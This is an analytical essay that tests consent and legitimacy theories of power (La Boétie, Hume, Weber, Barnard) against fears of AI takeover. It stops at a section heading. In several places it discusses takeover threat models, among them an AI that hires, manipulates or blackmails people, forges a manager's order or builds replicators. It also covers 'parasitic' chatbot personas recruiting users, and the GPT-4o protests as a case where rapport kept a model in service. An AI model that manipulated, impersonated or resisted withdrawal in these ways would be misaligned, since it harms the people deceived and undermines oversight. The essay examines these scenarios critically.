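# Would anyone obey an AI's orders? Consent and legitimacy theories of power

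## What an order needs in order to be obeyed, and why the question arises for AI

Consent theories of power hold that a ruler, a manager or an officer can get an order carried out only while the people who receive it go along with it. Étienne de La Boétie wrote one version of this idea in sixteenth-century France, and David Hume wrote another in eighteenth-century Britain. The versions that scholars still argue over come from three twentieth-century writers. The sociologist Max Weber traced obedience to a belief in the ruler's right to command. The telephone executive Chester Barnard held that the person receiving an order decides whether it has authority. Gene Sharp, a theorist of nonviolent resistance, held that rulers depend on the cooperation of the ruled.

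The same idea has since appeared in the debate over artificial intelligence. Some writers fear that a very intelligent AI system could take control of human affairs. A skeptic can answer that controlling people depends on their obedience, and that people have no particular reason to obey a computer program.

### One order, three senders

Suppose an accounts clerk receives the message "Transfer the funds today." An AI system might have sent it under its own name. It might instead have signed the message with the name of the clerk's manager, without the manager's knowledge. Or the manager might have approved the payment and left the system to pass on the instruction. The request is the same in all three cases, but the clerk's reason for acting on it differs. If the sender is openly an AI, he may well wonder what right it has to give him instructions. The forged name keeps that question from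 arising, at least until he notices the forgery. If the manager has approved the payment, the answer is that the system is passing on the manager's instruction.

Four terms distinguish these cases. Power is the ability to get things done, including by getting others to act, whatever their reasons. If the money moves, the sender had the power to move it, even under a forged name. Authority is power that works through commands, which people follow because they accept the source as entitled to give them. Legitimacy is people's belief that someone has this right to command. Compliance means carrying out an order for any reason, including pay, fear, habit or deception. A bank statement will show whether the clerk complied, but not whether anyone had authority over him, because that depends on why he paid.

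When an AI system forges a manager's name on an order, the clerk who follows it thinks he is obeying his manager, although the manager has given no order. The system is using borrowed authority, which belongs to one person or office while another uses it. Authority can be borrowed by impersonation, as here, or by delegation, when the manager has knowingly lent it. The clerk may be unable to tell which has happened.

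A command also differs from other ways of getting someone to act. Advice ("the supplier charges interest from tomorrow") gives him a fact to weigh for himself. A request leaves him free to refuse without doing anything wrong, and a paid exchange offers him something he wants in return. Someone who commands him expects him to treat the order itself as reason enough to act. People often mix these, and a manager's "could you" is usually an order phrased as a request. But only the person giving a command needs the standing to give it, while an adviser needs to be believable and a buyer needs money.

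A person's standing need not match their bargaining strength. The online essay *Three Notions of "Power"* opens with Zhu Di, emperor of China from 1402 to 1424. Foreign envoys brought him gifts with a show of submission, and he sent them home with presents that were often worth more. Its next example is Kevin Systrom, a founder of Instagram, which had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. He had hardly anyone to command but presumably a great deal of money. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) makes a related distinction between power-over, the ability to get other people to do what they otherwise would not, and power-to, the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions. Power-to need not involve obedience, so a theory of obedience covers only part of what people mean by power.

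The word "legitimacy" is ambiguous: it can mean the belief that someone has the right to rule, or the truth of that belief. In *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Christoph Engel (2026) separates the descriptive sense from the prescriptive one and holds that, in political practice, the descriptive sense amounts to belief and trust. A voter, for example, cannot check how much her vote influenced any decision, so she can only form a view about it.

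Even in a laboratory, it is hard to tell whether people accept a procedure or just approve of its results. Engel and his colleagues paid participants a fixed income for a tedious task, then asked them to pay 30% of it as a tax that went to recipients on a list of ten organisations. Participants could give up a little of their income for a say in the choice. The more say they had, the more faithfully they paid the tax, which looks like respect for a fair procedure. But most of them also expected, correctly, to find other people's choices acceptable, and Engel concludes that they wanted a say mainly to steer the money. Similarly, an experiment in which people do what a machine tells them does not by itself establish whether they think the machine has any right to give them orders.

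### The dependence of rulers on the ruled

Harry Kurz, who translated La Boétie's *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* in 1942, dates the essay to 1548, when La Boétie was about eighteen. Another edition dates it a few years later. The essay circulated in manuscript, and after La Boétie's death French Protestants printed it anonymously to attack the crown that had massacred them.

La Boétie was puzzled that a million people would serve one man, often a feeble one, who "has no other power than the power they give him." The tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, like anybody else, so he depends on some of his subjects to spy on and beat the others. La Boétie concluded that nobody needs to attack the tyrant. "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed," he told his readers, and the tyrant would fall like a colossus without its pedestal.

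He conceded that force sometimes compels a people to obey, as when Athens lost a war and had to serve the Thirty Tyrants. Deceit can do it too. In his example, the people of Syracuse, thinking only of the immediate danger, gave Dionysius command of their army. Dionysius came back victorious and went from captain to king, and then to tyrant. Habit then sustains the obedience, because the first generation submits under compulsion, but its children obey without regret, having known nothing else. So a power that rests on cooperation may have begun as authority temporarily delegated for one narrow purpose, and it may last for decades without anyone deciding to renew it.

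A peasant who refuses to serve while others keep obeying is likely to be punished. La Boétie passes over this difficulty quickly, writing as though a nation could make up its mind the way a person does.

Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* that because the many are always stronger than the few who govern them, the governors "have nothing to support them but opinion." He meant this to hold for the most despotic and military governments as well as the freest. La Boétie had already denied, later in the *Discourse*, that a tyrant's protection comes from guards and sentries, and Hume's essay contains a good reason why. An emperor of Rome might drive his unarmed subjects like cattle, but he needed his praetorian guard to be willing and had to lead them "like men, by their opinion." This narrows the theory, because a ruler's dependence, meaning how much he needs a particular group's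 cooperation, may be very high for the palace guard and close to nothing for the farmers.

Hume divided the opinion that supports governments into opinion of interest and opinion of right. Opinion of interest is the belief that people benefit from having a government, and that the present one is as good as any other they could easily establish. Opinion of right concerns who is entitled to hold power and who is entitled to hold property. It comes largely from age. Hume wrote that "Antiquity always begets the opinion of right," and that nations will spend blood and treasure on an old name. In "Of the Original Contract," he described philosophers who held that people owe allegiance only where they have promised it. That thesis is about duty, whereas Hume's claim about opinion is about what keeps a government in power, which can be a false belief, even for centuries.

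Hume also argued that reward, fear and admiration could not secure obedience without a prior opinion of right or public interest. People look for favours first from their friends, and would not expect them from strangers unless those strangers already held office or seemed about to. Fear is not enough because a tyrant, "as a single man," can hurt only the few people within his reach. To hurt anyone else he needs helpers, who need a reason to help him. The public may greatly admire wisdom and virtue in a sovereign, but a wise man without a public character has little influence "beyond a narrow sphere."

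These three arguments do not apply equally well to AI. The argument about wisdom is nearly the same as the modern sceptic's case that an extraordinary mind in a private station would achieve little. The argument about fear depends on each ruler having only one body, so it would lose its basis against a system that operated thousands of machines. The argument about reward shows why nobody can found a state on private promises alone, but getting a package delivered requires much less than that, and Hume allowed that the prospect of reward can add to a magistrate's influence over particular people.

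### The sceptical argument

The argument for doubting that a very intelligent AI could rule people can be put in four lines.

1. A software system acts largely through other people.
2. People follow commands only from sources they accept as entitled to give them.
3. An AI system is not such a source.
4. So its intelligence does not give it command over people.

The first argument comes from *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk by the web developer Maciej Cegłowski against the fear of runaway AI. In his example, the physicist Stephen Hawking wants to get his cat into a carrier. He can model the cat's behaviour brilliantly, but he can do nothing if the cat does not want to go in. An AI on a server somewhere would begin in a similar position and "would have to talk to people to get what it wants." Cegłowski adds that Einstein, a burly man, could try to force a cat into the carrier, but that brute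 force has nothing to do with intelligence. He also notes that Australian soldiers with machine guns lost to the emus in the 1930s. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) retold the cat example this June.

Cegłowski's joke about Hawking and his cat is a poor model of command, because the cat has no idea what Hawking is asking. His point is that a wide gap in intelligence may leave the more intelligent party unable to influence the other at all, which is a different worry from whether it has the standing to give orders.

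The point about standing comes from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. He argues that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains confuses it with power, because that definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived, which nobody believes. Power, he writes, comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. Donald Trump is powerful because he heads a government that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate, and greater intelligence would not give anyone else the same power. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died a pauper, while Britain, which had many inventors like him, acquired an empire.

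Patel grants that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. But he claims that current systems are trained to be good at particular valuable tasks, such as coding, and that this training has little to do with acquiring power. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, which would still leave machines with plenty of power.

Others reach the fourth line without discussing obedience. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that human-level AI would soon lead to systems far beyond us. In his review, *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), Davis objected to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size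 made humans masters of the planet. Davis replied that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect, and suggested that a superintelligence might stand to us as an elephant stands to a mouse. David Chapman similarly argues in *Better without AI* that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that accumulated culture, rather than a change in innate intelligence, made the difference. He complains that writers on AI risk seldom examine which powers superintelligence would bring, or how.

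The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related but different argument. They describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and they reject treating it as a separate species. On this view, there is no more need to ask whether an AI has standing to give orders than whether a telephone does, because the authority belongs to whoever is using it.

The argument in these four lines is weaker than it looks because the word "follow" in the second is ambiguous. If it means obeying someone because of their right to command, the premise is true by definition, and the conclusion is only that an AI lacks authority. If it means doing what an order says, the premise is false, because people also do what they are told for money, from fear, out of habit and by mistake. A sceptic who wants the larger conclusion, that an AI could not get much done, has to add that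 commands from accepted sources are the main way of getting people to act, and that people will go on being needed. Both are empirical claims, and most of the published replies attack one of them.

### The replies, premise by premise

Matthew Graves answered Cegłowski on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. In *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), he argued that in a modern economy an internet connection is enough for an AI to act in the world. The AI could use it to trade stocks, email subordinates, hire freelancers or permanent staff, telephone people, rent computing hardware and copy its own code. If it needed a cat in a carrier, it could hire someone from TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs. He also argued that humans are easier to persuade, hire or blackmail through a text channel than any animal, because they act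 on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning.

Some items on Graves's list, such as trading stocks and renting hardware, bear on the first premise, because they need no one's obedience at the moment of action. Hiring, persuading and blackmailing bear on the second, because they get people to act without relying on anyone's right to command. "Email subordinates" is different. Anyone can send an email, but having subordinates requires already holding an office, and the sceptic is asking how a program would come to hold one. Graves's reply about the cats is stronger than it may look. Cats cannot fall for a forged order because they cannot understand orders, whereas the capacity that lets people recognise a president or a payroll department also lets a stranger talk them into things.

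According to his critic Cegłowski, Bostrom thinks an AI would need to master six abilities to take over the world: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. The second premise fails for social manipulation, since a manipulated person does what the manipulator wants without accepting any claim to command. In Cegłowski's account, people would let the system use factories or make DNA to its design because it had modelled their emotions and persuaded them. Once it had built its own replicators, it would no longer need these people, and nanofactories would produce nerve gas all over the globe. The first premise would then fail too, so the sceptical argument applies only to the period before the replicators exist. Theories of obedience cannot settle whether such machines are possible, which is a question for chemists and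 engineers.

Davis doubted the claim about manipulation. He wrote that a master manipulator would need a good understanding of what people consider moral, and that a system that came across as completely amoral would be at a very great disadvantage. That seems right about a crude system. But Davis also thought that an understanding of human ethics is one of the easier things to give an AI, and a system with that understanding need not come across as amoral, even if it acts amorally. He further claimed that a system able to understand morality could readily be made to follow it. That claim is about the system's motives, and it gives no reason to think that people would see through a system whose makers had failed to make it moral.

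MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* makes the narrower complaint that Davis credits Bostrom with stronger claims than Bostrom made, such as that intelligence would bring virtual omnipotence. The correction matters because a sceptic who shows that no one could rule the world by cleverness alone has not shown that an AI system would be safe. To do great harm, it would not need to command eight billion people, and might need only a few dozen for a few months.

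Bales, drawing on Bostrom and others, sets out an argument that challenges the third premise. AI systems may come to exceed humans in many domains and to outnumber them. They would also be part of military and economic systems, because people had put them there. On this account, nobody needs to accept an AI as a ruler, because people would hand over power piece by piece, for reasons that seemed good at the time, as the Syracusans did. Bales names the writer Holden Karnofsky among those whose central concern is that humanity as a species would lose its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, which Bales calls disenfranchisement. That could happen without a machine ever giving a person an order. Bales's own guess, however, is that AI will not seek power insatiably. He also finds that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require AI systems to gain extremely strong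 forms of power, and that the case for this happening is speculative.

According to The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares opens with a different supposition, that there is an AI smarter than any human who has ever lived. The reviewer has serious complaints about the rest of the book but considers this its strongest part and agrees that such a system could probably kill us. If so, the fourth line of the sceptical argument can be true and still offer little comfort, because killing people does not require their obedience. It may require some people's help beforehand, and the supposition alone does not settle that question.

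A reader of Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum made a related point. Among humans, power goes to whoever can direct other people, because the talents needed for a large project are spread across many people and someone has to bring them together. Thousands of near-identical copies of one capable system might combine a physicist's knowledge with a politician's skill with people, and so would have much less need for a leader whom others accept. Such systems would also gain more direct control over the physical world in time. This argument challenges the first premise, but only for systems that have both the skills and the machinery.

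Much of the disagreement is about the means an AI system would use. To get the clerk to send the funds, it could order him to do so openly and in its own name, which works only if the third premise is true of him. It could pay him or somebody else, in which case the second premise no longer applies, because the person paid is selling a service. It could impersonate his manager and so use authority it does not have. It could act through an existing office, either with the manager's real approval or by advising a manager who signs whatever it drafts. Or, if the company has given it access to the bank account, it could do the clerk's job itself, leaving nobody in the office who could refuse.

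## Weber: obedience rests on belief in a right to command

Weber (1922), in the posthumous *Economy and Society*, defined domination (*Herrschaft*) as the probability that a given group of people will obey a command with a given content. The English translation of the book's first part, *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, uses "imperative control" and "imperative co-ordination", though many scholars now prefer "domination". Weber distinguished domination from power, which he defined as the probability that someone can carry out his will despite resistance, on whatever basis. A creditor who forces the sale of a debtor's house has power in this sense, without needing the debtor to obey a command.

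### Domination as a probability

It makes sense to define domination as a probability. A ruler still rules on a day when he gives no orders, because people would probably obey if he gave one, and a few desertions do not show that he has lost command of his army. Weber treated legitimacy in the same way. For a sociologist, he wrote, it is only the probability that enough people will hold the relevant attitudes and act on them.

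Anyone who uses the definition must also specify the command and the group. The accounts clerk will very likely pay a supplier when his manager tells him to, and will very likely refuse to lie in court for her. A clerk at the firm next door will do neither for her. So whether anyone would obey an AI depends on what it tells them to do and who they are. Many users might do a breathing exercise because a chatbot told them to, but hardly any of them would quit their jobs for that reason.

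In Weber's sense, a person obeys when he acts on a command because it is a command, whatever he thinks of its content. He may also agree with it, and Weber did not think the difference between submitting and agreeing mattered for classifying authority.

Weber also distinguished authority from other kinds of influence. Skill in discussion, erotic attractiveness and economic strength can all give influence, but none of them alone puts anyone in a position to give orders. A big bank that forces smaller banks into a cartel has authority over them only once its managers can send them instructions, expect them to comply whatever the instructions contain, and check that they have done so. Weber admitted that the transition from influence to authority is gradual, and that the host of a fashionable salon may come close to having authority.

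### What people obey, and when they stop

Weber concluded from experience that rulers never willingly rely on habit or self-interest alone. They also try to make people believe in their right to rule, and Weber classified systems of command by the kind of right their rulers claim.

Under traditional authority, people obey a person because custom gives him his position. Custom also limits his power. Within those limits he can hand out favours as he likes, but he endangers his position if he oversteps them. His subjects will then turn on him for breaking with custom, without rejecting the custom itself. Anyone who wants a new rule has to present it as an old one that a wise person has rediscovered.

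Under legal authority, which Weber also called rational, people obey rules. A tax inspector can demand to see a firm's accounts because the law gives her office that power. The firm's owner can refuse if she tells him to mow her lawn, because he owes her no obedience as an individual. When she leaves the job, her authority over his accounts passes to her replacement. The rules work only while people accept that they were validly made.

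Charismatic authority belongs to a leader whom followers regard as extraordinary, such as a prophet or a war hero. Weber took the word "charisma", which means "gift of grace", from early Christianity. Followers trust the leader personally and believe that everyone he calls has a duty to recognise him. But he has to keep proving himself. They are likely to stop believing in him if he fails for long, and above all if his leadership does not benefit them. In China, even a drought or a flood counted against the emperor, who had to do public penance and might have to abdicate.

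Weber did not expect to find these types in pure form. An elected president holds office under the law, but he may also have supporters who would follow him even if he left office.

### The ruler's staff

Weber knew that many people obey without believing in anyone's right to command. Some obey out of habit or calculated self-interest, some feign loyalty, and some are too weak or helpless to do otherwise. He required only a minimum of willingness, meaning some interest in obeying, even a mercenary one. He also allowed that authority can begin with a free contract, as when a worker takes a job and comes under the employer's orders.

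Weber therefore offers little support for the second premise of the sceptical argument, that people follow commands only from sources they accept as entitled to give them. He claimed that custom, personal advantage, affection and ideals, even combined, do not hold a system of command together reliably enough, and that belief in its legitimacy normally provides the additional support it needs.

Belief matters most among the administrative staff, Weber's term for the officials, soldiers and managers who carry out a ruler's commands. A ruler of many people normally needs such a staff, and the arrangement is relatively unstable if only money ties them to him. The public's belief matters less. When a ruler and his staff share an obvious interest against a helpless population, they can drop even the pretence of legitimacy towards it. Weber's examples include the praetorians, whom Hume had also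 picked out. Such a ruler still needs some kind of standing with his guards.

A simple calculation, not Weber's own, shows how dependable a staff has to be. If an order must pass through five officials, and each independently carries out nine orders in ten, it will get through about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If each carries out 99 orders in 100, it will get through about 95% of the time.

On this view, an AI would not have to convince the public of anything, but it would need some people in the right jobs to keep following its orders even when they did not feel like it.

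### Custom and office

At present an AI has no claim to traditional authority, because its maker replaces it every year or two, too soon for immemorial custom to form around it. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, counted 641 days between the release of OpenAI's model GPT-4o and its retirement from the chatbot ChatGPT. It was the default model for 451 of those days, the longest such run of any model excluding the original.

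Habit forms faster. La Boétie thought one generation was enough for people to obey without regret, and a driver who has followed a navigation app for ten years may turn left before thinking about it. Weber used a separate term, "discipline", for prompt obedience that comes from habit. It requires no belief about whether the source of the orders has a right to give them.

Legal authority looks more promising for a machine because it hardly matters who holds the office. Engel points out that traffic lights replaced policemen long ago. A driver who stops at a red light at three in the morning, with nobody around, is obeying the traffic law and doesn't think the light itself has a right to command him. An AI system could issue binding decisions in the same way if the rules gave it an office, or gave its output the force of an official's decision. Weber's observation that a bureaucracy goes on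 working for whoever controls it suggests that the staff might accept this with little resistance.

However, the rules would have to come from people who already had the authority to make them. A program that declared itself the tax office would have no more authority than a stranger who did the same. It is less clear whether the public would accept a properly appointed machine. Early research found that people were averse to algorithms, according to Engel, but more recent work suggests their attitudes depend on context.

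### Devotion to a chatbot

Charisma is harder to rule out for an AI because it requires neither ancestors nor an appointment. Weber defined it as a quality of an individual personality, but he thought only the followers' view of their leader mattered, and he declined to judge whether the gift was real. His examples include shamans, a politician carried away by his own demagogic success, and Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, who he thought might have been a very sophisticated swindler. By this standard, a chatbot's lack of real wisdom or an inner life would not prevent it from having charismatic authority. Weber also compared the search for a new Dalai Lama with the choice of a new Apis, the sacred bull of ancient Egypt, although the bull needed priests to tell people what it wanted.

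Some chatbots have devoted followers. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and took GPT-4o away from most users. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) recounts that thousands of people protested within hours. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend." The company restored GPT-4o as an option within days, then retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 with about two weeks' notice.

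Two researchers coded all 1,482 English-language posts that Lai collected under the hashtag #keep4o over nine days that August. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it for practical purposes. One person in the second group, a creative professional, called its loss without notice a huge blow to business. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and Lai warns that people writing for an audience may exaggerate their grief.

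Wu gathered 61,846 original posts under the same hashtag, from August 2025 to March 2026, and sorted them with GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model. Users wrote that the model had become valuable to them over long use, that its replacement was inadequate, and that the company's decisions were unreasonable. So the protest was only partly about grief, and some protesters had the ordinary complaint that a product they relied on had got worse.

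Still, this looks something like a charismatic following. The users were devoted to one model and would not accept a replacement just because its makers called it more advanced. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model with a strong emotional rapport with its users can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. A system that wanted to stay in service would have gained six more months from protests like these, without having to ask.

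But the protesters were petitioning OpenAI, not taking orders from GPT-4o. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of comments in Japanese and English, quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning over the loss of "a friend of my heart" and went on, "Please let us choose the earlier model again." That plea treats the company as the party with the right to decide. Another user, whom Lai quotes, wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." This is how a customer talks about a supplier, and it would be odd for a disciple to talk about a prophet this way.

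A stranger group of users behaves more like disciples. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) describes going through hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, to learn what chatbots were doing with users who had apparently become psychotic. She found people who posted messages on behalf of personas, the characters that a chatbot can take on in conversation. In *Parasitic AI*, another version of her investigation published by the nonprofit CivAI, the personas claim to be sentient and are obsessed with a quasi-religious doctrine about "The Spiral" and recursion.

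Lopez concluded that the personas were convincing users to do things that promoted certain interests, one of which was to "awaken" more personas of the same kind. Most cases did not involve psychosis. She thought many of the cases were fairly benign, though most seemed parasitic to her.

Weber would have recognised the doctrine, the mission and the followers who recruit, but these cases are weak evidence of obedience. Lopez specifically searched for such accounts, so her search cannot show how common they are, and readers cannot tell from a Reddit post why its author wrote it. Some users may have felt they were under orders. Others may have believed they were helping a fellow being in distress, or may just have enjoyed the material. Pasting a text into a forum also takes very little effort, whereas the disciples Weber described lived on gifts and cut themselves off from ordinary work and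 family life.

### Winning an argument

The most careful measurements are of persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. The persuader was a human or an AI model, and nobody told the participants which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

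The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win £1,000. Their conversations raised agreement by 8.3 points more than the control chat did, and conversations with AI raised it by another 4.6 points. AI also beat professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm by 5.9 points. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

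The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were accurate.

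In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Beforehand, they talked either to Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with a control chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

These effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with the participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When participants from the fourth experiment got a new £1 to divide, neither kind of persuader had a detectable effect.

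Weber would have put all this down to skill in discussion, which he classed as influence. Someone who has been persuaded acts, if he acts at all, on his own new opinion of a proposal, whereas someone who obeys an order acts on it whatever his opinion. The AI also lost its advantage when it had to make fewer claims, while an order need not come with any. The participants did not know that they were talking to a machine, so the experiments could not have measured whether they accepted a machine's right to tell them what to do. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling a message as AI-generated does not make it less persuasive, but being convinced by an argument that one knows came from a machine is still not obedience.

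Attachment is insufficient for a similar reason. A man may do a great deal for a friend, but he decides for himself what to do and may decide the friend is being foolish.

Either could still turn into command. Every ruler tries to cultivate belief in his right to rule, and an AI that argued well could do the same. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to different groups of humans. Nobody has shown that people can be persuaded as easily about whom to obey as about British policy. The effects also faded, which suggests that an AI would have to keep talking to the people it had persuaded, though chatbots already talk to people repeatedly.

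The averages in these experiments are also little guide to how the few most responsive people would behave. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week. If one in 100,000 among 300 million users became a true follower, there would be 3,000 followers. That rate is invented, but a ruler who needs only a staff could accomplish a lot with 3,000 people if some of them held useful jobs.

Evidence of actual command would require an AI to give orders openly, in its own name and without reasons, to people it neither paid nor threatened. Some of the orders would need to be unwelcome or seem pointless, since following a welcome one proves little. For a harmless test, an experimenter could have the AI tell its followers to get up at five every morning for a month, and send the same message to a second group from an AI they had never used. If the first AI's followers complied far more often,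 kept it up, and condemned those who stayed in bed, they would fit Weber's description of charisma well. The condemnation matters because charismatic followers think they have a duty to recognise the leader. Neither the GPT-4o protests nor the Spiral personas supply evidence of this kind.

### After the first leader

Weber thought that pure charisma exists only while a movement is starting. The followers want their community to last, and the leader's staff want this even more because they want secure positions and a normal family life. Gifts and booty cannot fund a permanent organisation, so a following that survives gradually becomes more like a traditional court or a legal bureaucracy. Weber called this change routinisation, and it usually becomes urgent when the leader is gone and someone has to replace him.

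The followers may look for a person with the right marks, as in the search for a new Dalai Lama, or they may consult an oracle. The leader or his staff may name the successor, but the followers have to recognise the choice. The gift may run in a family. It may also pass by ritual, as when a bishop lays his hands on a new priest. Weber explained that the gift then belongs to the office and no longer depends on the priest's personal qualities.

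A software leader need not die, and in principle someone could run the same model unchanged for centuries, but the company that owns it has reasons to replace it. OpenAI in effect named GPT-4o's successor in August 2025, and during the launch it asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy. Many of the old model's followers refused to accept the successor, and Wu concludes that users do not necessarily see a technical successor as a replacement. A software leader would also find it hard to keep a following if its owner could substitute another model mid-conversation. In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service might do this during conversations on sensitive or emotional topics, whichever model the user had picked.

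When the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users tried to manage the succession themselves by "reincarnating" their companions on another service, according to an earlier study that Lai describes. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up to Lopez's post, discusses personas that spread between users and models through "seeds" and "spores", which are texts meant to bring out the same character in another chatbot. This is close to Weber's transmission by ritual, since anyone with the right words can pass on the charisma. It would also make a poor chain of command, because every copy would be a leader. Weber observed that charismatic leaders with rival claims can settle them only by some kind of contest.

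For an AI leader to last, then, people would probably have to build an organisation around it, with a regular income, paid posts and rules about which version of the model counted as the real one. The people who ran the organisation would have good reasons to keep it going, and they would also gain power over the leader. According to Weber, a founder can resist his staff's attempts to set entry tests for new members, but a successor chosen by the staff cannot. By that stage the followers would be obeying an office, and they might go on doing so for generations without feeling anything for any machine that held it. But as long as the staff were human, they could rewrite the rules that gave the machine authority.

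## Barnard: the person who receives an order decides whether it has authority

Barnard rose through the telephone company AT&T and was president of one of its subsidiaries, New Jersey Bell, from 1927 to 1948. In *The Functions of the Executive* (1938), he held that an order's authority depends on whether the person who receives it accepts it as governing what they do for the organisation, not on who sent it.

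Barnard noticed that people disobey a surprising number of orders even in the best organisations. He also liked a remark by James Harbord, an American general in the First World War, that an army is a kind of democracy because it does not advance until the men in the ranks have silently voted to go.

Weber asked why people believe that a ruler has a right to command, whereas Barnard looked at individual messages. *The Theory of Authority and Communication* (Isomura, 2021) describes authority in Barnard's sense as the character of a communication that an organisation's contributors accept, with their consent as its source. A manager can therefore have authority when she asks for a report but not when she asks for a loan. This is a looser idea than accepting that someone is entitled to command, since a worker who complies with an order only because it suits him has, for Barnard, still accepted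 its authority.

The sceptic's third premise is that people do not accept an AI system as entitled to command them. On Barnard's account, this premise is too general to be true or false, because people may accept some of the system's messages and reject others.

### Four conditions

According to Barnard, a person accepts an order only if four conditions hold: he understands it; he believes, when he decides, that it is consistent with the organisation's purpose; he believes that it is compatible with his personal interest as a whole; and he is mentally and physically able to carry it out.

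Understanding an order often takes work, because many orders are general and the recipient has to decide what they require of him in particular. Barnard's example of an order that conflicts with the organisation's purpose was telling a waterworks employee to blow up an essential pump. If an order might wrongly appear to conflict with that purpose, he advised executives to explain why it didn't. When an order is too burdensome, the recipient may resign, though Barnard thought malingering was more common. Nor can a person obey an order that is even slightly beyond his ability.

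The conditions about purpose and interest depend on what the recipient believes at the time, even if the belief is false. The waterworks employee might blow up the pump if he thought a new one was arriving that afternoon.

### Why most orders go unquestioned

People don't work through Barnard's four conditions every time a manager gives an order. *Authority Revisited*, an article in a journal for people who train managers, raises this as a difficulty for the purest form of the theory, because people obey many orders automatically, without really accepting the manager who gives them.

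Barnard answered that sensible managers avoid giving orders that people will refuse, because refusals damage discipline and morale. He added that each person has a zone of indifference, the range of orders he follows without questioning their authority. Of all the orders a person might receive, he would certainly refuse some and might go either way on others. He would follow the rest without a thought, mostly because they are the kind of thing he expected when he joined. For example, a soldier in an army that moves around a region does not much mind which town it sends him to.

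The zone is wider when the benefits a person gets from the organisation greatly exceed the burdens it puts on him. Barnard counted pride in good work and pleasant company among the benefits, but an example in money is simpler. Suppose one packer's job is worth £80 a week more to him than his best alternative, and another's is worth only £5 more. Their manager moves both to the cold store, which each would pay £20 a week to avoid. The first packer grumbles but accepts the move, because the job is still worth £60 a week more to him than the alternative. The second would do better to leave.

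Colleagues add to the pressure to obey. A packer who refuses to pack holds up the people loading the lorries, so anyone who benefits from the organisation has a reason to want the others to follow its ordinary orders. Barnard thought this shared feeling made people reluctant to question orders in or near the zone. It does not support an order that the colleagues themselves find unacceptable.

People in organisations nevertheless talk as though authority came down from the top. Barnard called this the fiction of superior authority and thought organisations needed it, because it lets people follow orders without feeling servile and pass responsibility upwards. A worker who ignores an instruction takes on the risk of being wrong about something his manager may understand better, which most people would rather avoid. The fiction also makes it clear to everyone that a person who defies orders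 for selfish reasons is attacking the organisation, not just defying his manager.

A worker could pass responsibility to an AI system in the same way if he expected the firm to back the system's instructions. "The system told me to" is a good excuse in a company that tells its staff to follow the system, but a poor one if the worker took instructions from a chatbot on his own phone.

Herbert Simon, a political scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, adopted Barnard's idea in *Administrative Behavior* (1947), for which Barnard wrote the foreword. Simon called it the zone of acceptance. This is a better name, because the packer who goes to the cold store is not indifferent to going. For Simon, a subordinate accepts authority when he lets a superior's decision guide him without examining its merits himself.

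A superior can also accept a subordinate's authority in this sense. Simon's example was an executive who accepts his secretary's recommendation about filing cabinets without examining it. By the same reasoning, a manager who approves whatever a scheduling program proposes has accepted the program's authority, even though the orders go out under her name.

### Who sent it, and from what office

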